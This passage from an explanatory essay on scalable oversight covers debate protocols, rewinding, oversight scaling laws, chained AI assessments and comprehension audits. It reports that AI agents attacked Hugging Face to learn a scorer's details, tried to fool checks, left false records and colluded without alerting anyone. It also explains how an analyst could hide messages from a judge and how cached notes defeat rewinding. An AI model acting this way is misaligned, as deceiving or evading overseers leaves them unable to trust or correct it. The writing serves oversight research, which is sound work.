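A checker may have information that the analyst lacks, as happened by accident in July. The agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would inspect their transcripts to see how they got their answers. OpenAI's scorer did not inspect the transcripts. The agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, when they could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours.

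The agents did not know how the scorer worked, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out. An analysis agent classified this as the main motive of about 60 per cent of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, although the investigators had no time to examine the classifications carefully. Keeping a check secret gives a capable analyst a reason to look for its details, so developers need to protect those details as well as withhold them.

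Doubts about AI analysis apply even more strongly to unaided human analysis. Wijk and colleagues say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Someone who rejects AI-based analysis because it might miss something should not be more confident in three people reading a tiny fraction of the same logs.

But this comparison only shows that AI-based analysis is better than the alternative. It may still be too unreliable to justify deploying a dangerous system, and a developer can always wait. People are also probably less likely than additional AI checkers to make the same mistakes as the AI analyst, because they did not learn from the same training. In July, people recognised the deceptive code change that two analysis agents had played down. Having people read even a small sample, chosen at random rather than by an AI system, can therefore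 be disproportionately useful.

The argument that AI systems can check one another is strongest when the checkers make independent errors and people can test them on cases with known answers. It fails when every checker has the same blind spot, or when the only evidence that a checker is reliable is another AI system's opinion.

An employee who receives a clean report can use known attacks to judge how reliable the checker is. If it finds all *n* of the attacks that people have planted at random in a set of logs, the employee can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than 3/*n* of attacks of that kind, or about 3 per cent after 100 successes. The employee's trust in a clean report should therefore depend on how closely a real attack would resemble the planted ones.

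| If a real attack took place | Chance of an attack after a clean report |
|---|---|
| It would resemble the planted ones, and the checker misses 3% of those | 0.3% |
| Half the time it would be of another kind, and the checker misses half of those | 2.9% |
| Half the time it would be of another kind, and the checker misses all of those | 5.4% |

More planted attacks of the same sort would barely change the last two rows. The employee would learn more from attacks that nobody on the testing team invented, such as those from real incidents. The July transcripts contain false records that Sol's first search missed, and people now know where many of them are. The employee could ask a new checker that had never seen the published accounts to search the same transcripts for deception, without hinting at tampering, and then count how many of the known false records it found.

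## Procedures that let a weaker judge check a stronger analyst

People can learn how far to trust a checker's reports by testing it on known attacks. Computer scientists have also designed procedures that rely less on trust, in which a judge questions more capable parties in a way that tends to expose false claims. This research is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a less capable judge can reliably evaluate a more capable system.

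### Questioning a stronger party

Most of these procedures build on interactive proofs, which theorists have studied since the 1980s. In these proofs, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that may be lying, then accepts or rejects its claim. The procedure must allow an honest prover to convince the verifier of a true claim and nearly always prevent a dishonest prover from convincing it of a false one.

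In a simple interactive proof, a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to the judge, and the analyst claims that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the analyst whether they have changed places. An analyst who sees two colours will be right every time. If the balls were the same colour, the analyst could only guess, and would get twenty answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the judge can be almost certain that the colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

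Checking AI systems is harder because their work often includes steps that no formula describes. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company broke. An expert could check each conclusion by reading everything, but that would be very expensive. Theorists model human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The classic theorems about interactive proofs do not carry over to computations that consult a black box, so researchers have had to look for other procedures.

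### A debate about a long calculation

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such procedure, called debate. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a less capable judge decides which system is right.

In a small example, the analyst claims to have done an eight-step calculation, starting from 3 and ending at 26. Each step squares the current number, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. The critic has done the same calculation and disagrees with the result.

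1. The judge asks for the number after step 4. The analyst says 5 and the critic agrees, so the mistake must be in steps 5 to 8.
2. The judge asks for the number after step 6. The analyst says 78 and the critic disagrees, so there must be a mistake in step 5 or step 6.
3. The judge asks for the number after step 5. The analyst says 26 and the critic agrees. They now disagree only about step 6, which turned 26 into 78.
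4. The judge works out step 6. The square of 26 is 676, adding 1 gives 677, and the last two digits are 77. The critic wins.

Each question halves the disputed part of the calculation, so a calculation with a billion steps would need about 30 questions, and the judge would still work out only one step. The analyst cannot hide a wrong answer by lying about the numbers in between, because the disputed part always starts from a correct number and ends at a wrong one, so it must contain a false step. A critic that attacks a correct calculation will lose, because the judge will find that the disputed step is right.

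*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dispute over a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The programmer, also an AI system, defends the function by tracing through it, and the critic disputes what a library function does at one point in the trace. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to find out which version is running, without reading the rest of the code.

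In both cases, the judge does not need to know beforehand how the analyst works or what could go wrong. The critic has to find the flaw, and the judge only has to settle the last point of disagreement. The judge can therefore still reach the right verdict when nobody foresaw the analyst's method.

### When neither side can find the flaw

For debate to work, the argument must break down into points the judge can settle correctly. One debater must also argue for the truth. Guan and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because people most need oversight when they do not know whether they can trust any AI model. Developers can encourage honest criticism by making each debater's gain the other's loss, but the debaters might still cooperate against the judge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July started cooperating without anyone telling them to.

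A debate can fail even when the critic is honest, if the critic cannot find the flaw in the opposing argument with reasonable effort. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it had come up in experiments as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. An analyst claims that a 600-digit number is prime, though it is really the product of two large primes. To support the claim, the analyst divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. The critic knows that one of these ten statements is false, because a fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But to say which one, the critic would have to locate a factor, and no known method can do that for such large numbers in a reasonable time. If the critic guesses, the analyst can divide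 the chosen range into ten again. After six rounds, the critic has about a one in a million chance of having guessed right every time.

Here, the judge could run the fast test. But many subjects have no such test, so the judge would see only an analyst who can defend every point and a critic who insists that something must be wrong. The judge cannot side with every critic who says this, because a dishonest critic could say it about a sound argument. An AI system could produce an obfuscated argument unintentionally, for example by building a safety assessment from thousands of plausible claims, one of which is false.

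In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version of debate that avoids the problem by requiring the analyst to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. For a large program, the analyst would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. This gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

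Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to keep the efficiency by giving the critic an easier job. Their protocol calls the analyst the prover and the critic the estimator. The estimator only has to say how likely each part of the prover's argument is to be true.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that it is correct.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few smaller claims.
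3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims to examine next.
5. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the prover also labels the estimator's probability for the current claim as too high or too low. It earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities imply that this label was correct. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the new probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in these comparisons.

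In the example of the false prime, the estimator says that the number is certainly not prime and gives each of the ten ranges a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor. These figures are consistent, so the prover has no contradiction to exploit. The prover can pick a range, but it probably contains no factor, so the estimator's figure is only 10 percentage points off. If the prover splits that range into ten, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover cannot show that the estimator is badly wrong anywhere, so it earns very little.

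An honest prover can trace a dishonest estimator's wrong probability through smaller and smaller claims until the estimator contradicts itself or a person judges the claim directly. The rewards grow each round, so catching the estimator late makes up for the prover's earlier losses.

The protocol has a cost, because an estimator could defeat a sound argument by giving many of its parts slightly low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend too delicately on its parts. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most

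*ρε*

where *ρ* is a fixed number and a lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument needs all of 100 claims to be true, *ρ* is 100.

The protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should be suspicious of arguments that depend precisely on many imprecise judgements. Mathematical claims often do depend on every step, so they suggest that debaters could use a proof checker for those and prover-estimator debate for the rest.

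The protocol is meant for training. Developers would need to run roughly *ρ*^*d* debates, where *d* is the number of rounds, before the rewards began to separate honest provers from dishonest ones. If the debaters keep halving a million-step calculation, *ρ* is 2 and *d* is 20, so developers would need about a million debates. The new protocol therefore saves little when every step has to be right.

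The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists and does not need vastly more computing power than the prover, but developers don't know how to build one. The proof's procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. The estimator's computation may also grow with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion.

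The guarantee applies on average, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular question. Researchers also needed time to get the theorem right. Three of the co-authors found an error in how an earlier version defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### A correct verdict with a chosen slant

Even a debater who argues for the right answer can choose which evidence to use. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The analyst can prove that it is with evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance. The verdict is correct and every statement may be accurate, but the judge has also received a message about the owner's conduct, which was not up for debate.

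Holland and colleagues use the 2024 version of debate to measure how much an analyst could convey in this way. At each step of a computation, the analyst estimates the probability that the next bit is 1, and the critic can challenge the estimate. The rules have to allow small errors because both sides estimate from random samples. A dishonest analyst can exploit this by shifting every estimate slightly up to convey one message, or slightly down to convey the opposite.

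If each nudge has size Δ and the computation has *T* steps, the information in the judge's record grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the record reveals the whole message. Similarly, a coin's slight bias is almost impossible to detect from a few tosses but clear after millions.

When the computation is least sensitive to errors, the theorem allows nudges of up to 1/2,400, which change the analyst's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. With nudges of that size, the analyst would need about six million steps, ignoring constant factors, to convey a single hidden yes or no. Longer computations could carry more hidden information.

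Holland and colleagues suggest letting the critic also object when recent estimates all lean the same way. The smallest lean the critic can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of steps it examines, so detecting a lean half as large takes four times as many steps. Under this rule, an honest analyst with the right answer wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and one with a detectable lean wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the result covers only a steady lean, so an analyst that varied the direction of its nudges according to a code might escape detection.

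The paper contains no experiments with AI models, and it proves only that a record can carry extra information, not that the information would change anyone's mind.

### Rewinding the analyst

Guan and colleagues propose a procedure that does not need an honest critic. It relies on rewinding, their term for saving an AI model's state and restoring it later. This lets a judge question the same analyst many times without the analyst remembering the other questions.

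1. The analyst carries out a computation and fixes a complete record of it, including the answers it says the black box gave. It encodes the record so that any two different records differ in many places.
2. The judge saves the analyst's state.
3. The judge asks for one entry in the record, restores the saved state and asks for another. The analyst cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first.
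4. The judge checks that the entries are consistent, then picks some of the black-box answers at random and puts the same questions to the black box directly.

The procedure works only if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the black-box answers change. A wrong result then requires many false answers, so random checks are likely to find one. If at least 31 per cent of the answers must be false for the result to be wrong, the chance that 77 random checks all miss them is at most 0.69^77, or about one in 2.6 trillion. The number of checks needed depends on this percentage, not on the length of the computation.

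Guan and colleagues tested the procedure on images of handwritten digits, as in a 2018 experiment in which two agents took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the whole image. Their black box was a small classifier that took six pixels as input and identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and took a majority vote. The researchers tested this on 50 images, increasing the number of sets from 256 to about 67 million.

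The judge needed a median of between 74 and 80 black-box questions at every size. With 67 million sets, the full computation needed about 840,000 times as many. Below about seven million sets, the judge took longer overall than the full computation. At the largest size, the judge took 1.9 milliseconds and the full computation took 16, but the analyst took about 60 times as long as the full computation to produce its record and answer the judge.

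A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system, on a computation without a black box. The analyst worked 1.8 to 2.1 times faster with rewinding, partly because it did not have to use cryptography to commit to its record.

These results are a proof of concept. Guan and colleagues chose images that gave robust results, and they note that the judge could have estimated a simple majority vote without an analyst by sampling about as many sets. They also assume that saving and restoring a model takes no resources, which would not be true for a large model.

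The guarantee fails if the analyst can leave notes somewhere that the judge does not reset, such as the software cache the July agents used. A developer relying on rewinding would have to close or reset every such channel, including ones nobody had thought of.

### How oversight fares as the gap in ability widens

In 2024, two groups, led by Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton, tested debate between language models and found that it could help a weaker judge reach correct answers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) then measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had up to 14 models play four games, mostly between February and April 2025. Each model played both as a guard, which tries to oversee, and as an evader, which tries to defeat the oversight. They measured each model's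 general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models.

They also gave each model a separate rating for each role in each game, using the Elo formula from chess. If *G* is the guard's rating and *E* is the evader's, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E* − *G*)/400))

A guard wins half the time against an evenly matched opponent, 24 per cent of the time if it is 200 Elo points behind, 9 per cent at 400 points and 1 per cent at 800. How quickly oversight fails therefore depends on how much an opponent's advantage in general ability raises its rating in the particular game.

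| Game | The guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy who eliminates them one by one | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge without the source text picks the right answer after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its normal tests | Evaders improve much faster than guards | 10.0% |
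| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, evaders hardly do | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues extrapolated the percentages in the last column from lines fitted to their results, allowing the guards to work up to the strongest evader through intermediate models when that helped. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no guard faced an evader 400 points above it.

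The estimates fall further at wider gaps. Debate has the highest figure in the table, at 51.7 per cent, but this is barely better than chance because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a guard acting at random would almost never win.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The evaders were instructed to deceive but had not been trained to do it. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no harder to spot, and many would have been obvious to a person. A model trained to evade oversight might do better.

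In more recent studies, the effect of debate depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on AI judges weaker than the debaters. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, though the drop was not statistically significant (*p* = .068). The title of an earlier paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), suggests a more favourable result for AI judges.

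GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, so tests with models released in 2026 would be more informative about the systems that companies now need to check. Until then, a developer who wants to use an AI judge should test that judge with and without debate.

### Which unforeseen methods a judge could assess

Debate can help with all three grades of unforeseen method, but not equally. Overseers understand a grade 1 method as soon as they see it, so the critic mainly saves them the work of searching. They understand a grade 2 method once someone explains it. The debaters supply that explanation piece by piece, and the critic has a reason to attack any false piece.

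Some methods are grade 3, meaning people can't recognize that they work even when shown them, only because there is too much to check. The queen sacrifice is an example, since it has more possible replies than anyone could go through. In a debate, the critic picks the reply it thinks is strongest, the analyst answers it, and they play on until the judge can see who is winning. The judge then follows one line of play instead of millions. The outcome is good evidence only if the critic plays well, because a weak critic might miss the reply that refutes the sacrifice.

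Debate is less useful when the judge lacks the necessary concepts. Two experts debating an air conditioner in front of an eleventh-century judge might narrow their disagreement to whether a gas cools when it expands. The judge could not settle that by reasoning alone, but could watch an experiment. If no safe experiment is available, as may happen with claims about future AI systems, the judge has to take one side's word.

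The employee who receives a clean report has a different problem, because one dangerous passage among a million harmless ones would make the report false. The claim that nothing is wrong is therefore neither stable nor robust, and with rewinding the judge would have to check nearly every passage. An ordinary debate suits this claim better, because a critic can refute it by pointing to one passage. If the critic finds nothing, the employee still has to ask how thoroughly it searched.

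The employee also has to ask the right question, since a critic debating whether the agents solved their tasks has no reason to mention stolen answers. The employee could ask more broadly whether the agents did anything objectionable, but people may disagree about what is objectionable.

Many debates would end in fuzzy judgements of this kind, and the theorems do not show that people get them right. The theory of debate defines the correct answer as the one that follows from the black box's answers. If the black box is human judgement and people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, even a perfectly run debate will reach a conclusion based on their mistake. Debaters trained to win could also learn to exploit such mistakes, a problem researchers call judge hacking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol does not solve.

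A debate about whether a new model is safe might quickly narrow to whether its good behaviour in tests shows how it will behave elsewhere. The judge would then have a much shorter question to answer, but people may be systematically wrong about it.

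## Letting each generation of AI assess the next

People might be able to assess an AI system about as capable as a good human researcher, even if they could not assess one far beyond human ability. One plan for getting through a takeoff is for people to verify such a system with great care, then use it to help them assess a slightly stronger one, which helps them assess the next, and so on. Each system is only slightly more capable than the one helping to check it, even if the last is far beyond anything people could have judged at the beginning.

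Under this plan, nobody has to foresee or even recognise the final system's methods. But the first assessment has to be right, and the later ones have to be reliable enough that mistakes don't build up along the chain.

### Research that people can test comes first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith argues that the plan has "a real shot". His first goal is an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks building such a system is easier than building an aligned superintelligence directly. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the weaker system, which could then do much of the remaining work faster than they could.

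Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only check whether a number, such as how often a model cheats, has improved. In what he calls normal science, they run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for safety, they can do little more than think and argue, and they often still disagree. He would have AI systems automate the testable research first, then do a great deal of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research.

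He suggests several experiments of this kind.

- Train a model on easy physics problems and see how well it does on harder ones that people can still mark. The result is evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for them to mark.
- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results.
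- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people spot them.

All three experiments rely on answers that somebody already knows, and a scheming model could undermine the first experiment by behaving well only on problems people can grade. Scheming models might also withhold good research. Carlsmith thinks developers might still get useful work from them if people could check it very thoroughly, but he finds that option frightening and would want it to be temporary.

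Even with this order of work, someone must decide that the first system is safe before relying on it. Carlsmith accepts that this decision is partly conceptual, because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without major conceptual advances, but Bowkis and colleagues expect serious errors to go unnoticed in this same overall safety assessment. Testable research can improve the evidence, but people would still have to judge how much that evidence shows.

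### When to hand over responsibility

Carlsmith's plan leaves room for people to supervise the work. In 2025, Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, considered what should happen once human supervision makes little difference. He imagines AI agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while an employee presses a button to approve deployments. The employee would not know if the agents were faking safety results. The company would in effect have handed responsibility to the agents without deciding to.

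Clymer would rather that developers did it deliberately, when two conditions hold.

1. The agents are more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters to the task.
2. The agents are about as safe as they appear in tests, and will probably remain at least as safe as people would be until the task is finished.

Clymer's two conditions compare agents with human overseers, who also make mistakes, leak secrets and ignore alarms. Agents could therefore meet both conditions and still cause a disaster, if people would have done no better. The conditions cover when handing over to agents is safer than keeping people in charge, but not whether a developer should do either.

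A developer could test the first condition by working with the agents for months, or by removing a year of safety research from their training data and asking them to rediscover it. The second condition is harder to test. Clymer mainly argues that agents that behave well in tests will probably behave well in similar tasks, unless they are faking. If the real task is much longer than any test, the agents must keep designing harder tests for one another. He also wants their errors to be independent, because otherwise a persuasive but bad philosophical argument could spread from copy to copy when no human is reading their work and able to object.

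One critic replied that faking is not the only danger, since a genuinely kind and honest musician might still make terrible decisions if put in charge of the economy. Clymer answered that developers would have to test the agents' skill separately, and could order them not to do anything obviously bad. That helps more with obvious harms than with a novel question on which the agents' judgement is poor and no person is still checking it.

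As a second layer of defence, Clymer suggests having agents monitor and test one another, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to avoid setting off an alarm. This arrangement may fail, because hundreds of agents joined in the July attack on Hugging Face and none alerted a person.

### Whether poor judges can train a good one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to Clymer's plan. He asked how people could train an AI system to report good arguments about alignment if they cannot tell good arguments from bad ones.

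His example was a funder whose staff believe, mostly out of conformity, that human-level AI is decades away. The funder runs essay contests on what it is getting wrong, and its judges always give the prize to someone who says there is even less to worry about. An AI system trained on those verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays. Nothing in the verdicts would teach it to tell the funder that it was wrong. (Yudkowsky had Open Philanthropy in mind, and others disputed his account of its views.)

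Clymer's first reply was to propose a series of AI systems, each imitating Yudkowsky over a longer period of work. Developers would train the first to imitate him doing three months of work. Copies of it would then build and check a system that imitates six months of his work, and so on up to decades. Each system would be only a small extension of the last, so the main thing to check would be whether the new one was faking.

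Another critic doubted that the copies could do this, because some thinking has to happen in sequence. Ten people with three months each may never reach an idea that one person would reach in six. The critic added that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this years earlier without success. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best one and said he had meant it as an illustration. He actually expects developers to train systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then teach them how people improve their opinions over time rather than which opinions people hold now.

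This reply works where events eventually settle the question. Carlsmith suggests training a system only on data from before a certain date and scoring its forecasts of what came next. Such a system could learn that its trainers were too complacent, even if human judges preferred a different answer. But no past event can settle whether a safety argument about superintelligence is sound. For those arguments, people would have to reward the system for changing its mind in ways that looked reasonable to them, and Yudkowsky's objection would apply again.

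If a developer catches a model planning to deceive people, training it until the detector no longer flags it may only teach it to hide its plans. A safer option is to discard the model, train another in a different way, and use the detector only to accept or reject the new model.

How well this works depends on how often training produces schemers. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of scheming models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If half of all training methods produce schemers, 10 per cent of the models that pass will be schemers, no matter how many models the developer discards before one passes. If 95 per cent of methods produce them, 68 per cent of the models that pass will be schemers. Both figures assume that the developer doesn't use the rejections to steer towards models the detector misses.

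People disagree about whether the first systems able to do top-level alignment research will be schemers. Carlsmith finds it plausible that they will not be. The critic who raised the question would be very surprised if the first attempt at such a system were not a schemer. Clymer called it a messy empirical question, and agreed that detecting and avoiding this kind of deception is the main problem to solve before handing over to AI.

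### How errors add up along the chain

Suppose that each assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right and that errors are independent. The chance that *n* assessments in a row are all right is

0.95^*n*

If each generation of AI has a 95 per cent chance of assessing the next correctly, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten assessments is about 40 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance of being right each time, it falls to about 10 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliable such assessments would be.

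In a fast takeoff, more generations of AI pass between human checks. In the table, people make their own thorough assessment every six months, and AI systems assess every generation in between.

| Time between generations | Steps in six months | Chance of an error at 95% per step | Chance of an error at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 | 10% | 2% |
| One month | 6 | 26% | 6% |
| One week | 26 | 74% | 23% |

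Developers could also take smaller steps, and more of them. A checker should find it easier to assess a system only slightly stronger than itself, but there are more assessments to get wrong. Ten steps with a 5 per cent chance of error each are about as risky as one leap with a 40 per cent chance. Dividing that leap into ten steps therefore helps only if it brings the risk of each step below 5 per cent.

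Making the steps between generations smaller does not reduce every risk. An assessment may fail because someone mislabelled the data or because everyone trusts the same faulty test. Suppose the risk of an error caused by the gap in ability is 40 per cent for a single leap and is proportional to the square of the step size, but every assessment also carries a fixed 1 per cent risk of error. The chance of at least one error is then 13 per cent over ten steps and 34 per cent over forty.

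Later generations may correct an error. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a fault, and each new generation has an even chance of finding and repairing a fault it inherits, the chance that the latest system is faulty levels off at about 9 per cent, however long the chain. This is a reasonable hope for honest mistakes. A scheming system would have no reason to repair the fault and might approve successors that shared it, so the 40 per cent figure is closer to the truth for scheming.

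The assumption of independence could also be wrong. If all ten assessments shared one blind spot, the chance of any error might be only 5 per cent, but an error would then affect all ten and no system in the chain could detect it. Adding more assessments with the same blind spot would not help. A check from outside the chain might, which is a reason to keep people able to make one.

### What automated safety research has achieved

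AI systems can already do some of the testable research that Carlsmith would automate first. The best example is the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents trained known faults out of smaller models using ideas that worked better than those of human researchers.

Those researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

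On three of the seven faults the researchers addressed, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general abilities. The researchers might have done much better if they could have revised their ideas after a failure, as the agents could. The study shows more clearly that agents can cheaply try many methods once people have decided what to measure.

The study's main limit is that it covered only faults that benchmarks could already score. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve performance on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests. The results therefore depended on having several good measures of each fault, which somebody had to build and validate. In Carlsmith's scheme, research scored this way is the easiest kind to evaluate, because a number either improves or doesn't.

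The agents also mostly worked on models weaker than themselves. Their main targets had between about two and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and were much weaker than Opus 4.8. Week-long runs on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters also reduced all ten faults, but the chain needs weaker systems to assess stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to this when it trained an early version of Opus 4.8, but it only had to improve scores on faults that people had named. It did not have to decide whether the new model was safe to rely on, which is the task the chain depends on.

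### Testing whether people still understand the work

People can check the chain from outside only if they still understand what their companies are building. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether they do. They argue that AI could produce more output than people can oversee long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers learning a software library understood it less well if they used AI.

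A comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate.

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They call those people to a meeting, at notice too short for them to learn what they should already have known.
3. For perhaps ninety minutes, the contributors explain the design, how the software behaves, why they made their decisions and what the results mean. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers.
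4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer adequately.

One critical gap in knowledge is enough for a failure. The company must then pause work on that contribution and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that someone understands the contribution. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything and the company must withdraw the affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

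Random audits would detect a general decline in understanding fairly quickly. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, Bodkin and colleagues calculate that the same chance requires 90 audits. By the same formula, it requires 459 if only 1 per cent would fail, so random audits are a poor way to find one dangerous project among hundreds. Auditors would need other clues, such as large changes that nobody appears to have reviewed.

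The audits would be expensive, because auditors need to be as expert as the staff they question and must spend months learning a company's systems. Teams would lose time to meetings, and a failure could delay an important release, so managers might coach staff to pass. Bodkin and colleagues try to limit coaching with short notice, follow-up questions and a rule that failures must not affect anyone's performance review. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one participant doubted red lines in general, because the more concrete a line is, the further it tends to be from the danger it represents.

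That criticism applies to comprehension audits too. The rules do not require contributors to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. Nearly every team would fail without this exemption, but it leaves out what matters most for a safety assessment. A team could explain every line of its training code and still not know whether the resulting model was scheming. The audits would show that people had kept up with the volume of work, which they need to do before they can judge it, but not that they had judged it correctly.

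### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Bodkin and colleagues want the auditors to be outsiders who work within the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding outside evaluators. Embedded evaluators could follow a model throughout its development and choose which records to examine. The investigators of the July attack had much less time and freedom.

Evaluators who have access may still lack independence. Those who rely on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it, and those who stay for years may come to share its staff's assumptions. Rotating evaluators would help, but each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. The company also takes a risk by letting more people see its secrets, and may restrict what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence.

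Embedded evaluators would have as much material to review as the staff, so they would probably use AI systems to search it. Their work would still be useful if they chose systems other than the company's own and tested them on cases with known answers. Their findings would protect people only if the company had agreed beforehand how it would act on them. This is the main reason to combine embedded evaluators with comprehension audits, which specify what must stop after a failed audit.

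### Slowing down and who gets ahead

Slowing development would mean fewer generations of AI between human checks. The proposals Bodkin and colleagues list include checkpoints at set levels of capability, limits on the computing power used for capabilities research, and a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. If the delay were three months and humans checked every six months, only about two generations could follow one another between checks, even if the company could otherwise build one every week. But if the delay also covered safety research, it would stop the company from using its best new models as checkers.

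Clymer thinks AI systems could do a lot even in a short time. If they worked ten times as fast as people, they could do the equivalent of five years of research in six months. The people judging that research would still have six months. Carlsmith thinks rushing through automated alignment research during a very rapid takeoff is extremely dangerous, and that extra time would be valuable even if the automation worked. He wants to automate the research partly because he doubts that the world will manage a long global pause.

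The usual argument against slowing down is that careful developers would stop while less careful ones carried on. Whether it succeeds depends on how likely a less careful developer is to take the lead and how much more dangerous it would be. Suppose that a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it goes ahead now and a 4 per cent chance if it waits, while a less careful rival has a 20 per cent chance. Waiting reduces the overall risk as long as the chance that the rival takes the lead is below 37.5 per cent. If the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe is 50 per cent, that limit falls to about 13 per cent.

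These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument may hold for one company without holding for an agreement among all the leading ones. A company that pauses alone for longer than its lead over its rivals will probably fall behind. If every leading developer pauses and can verify that the others have too, a careless rival is much less likely to take over. A company with a lead of several months can also use some of that time for checking before it needs anyone else's agreement.
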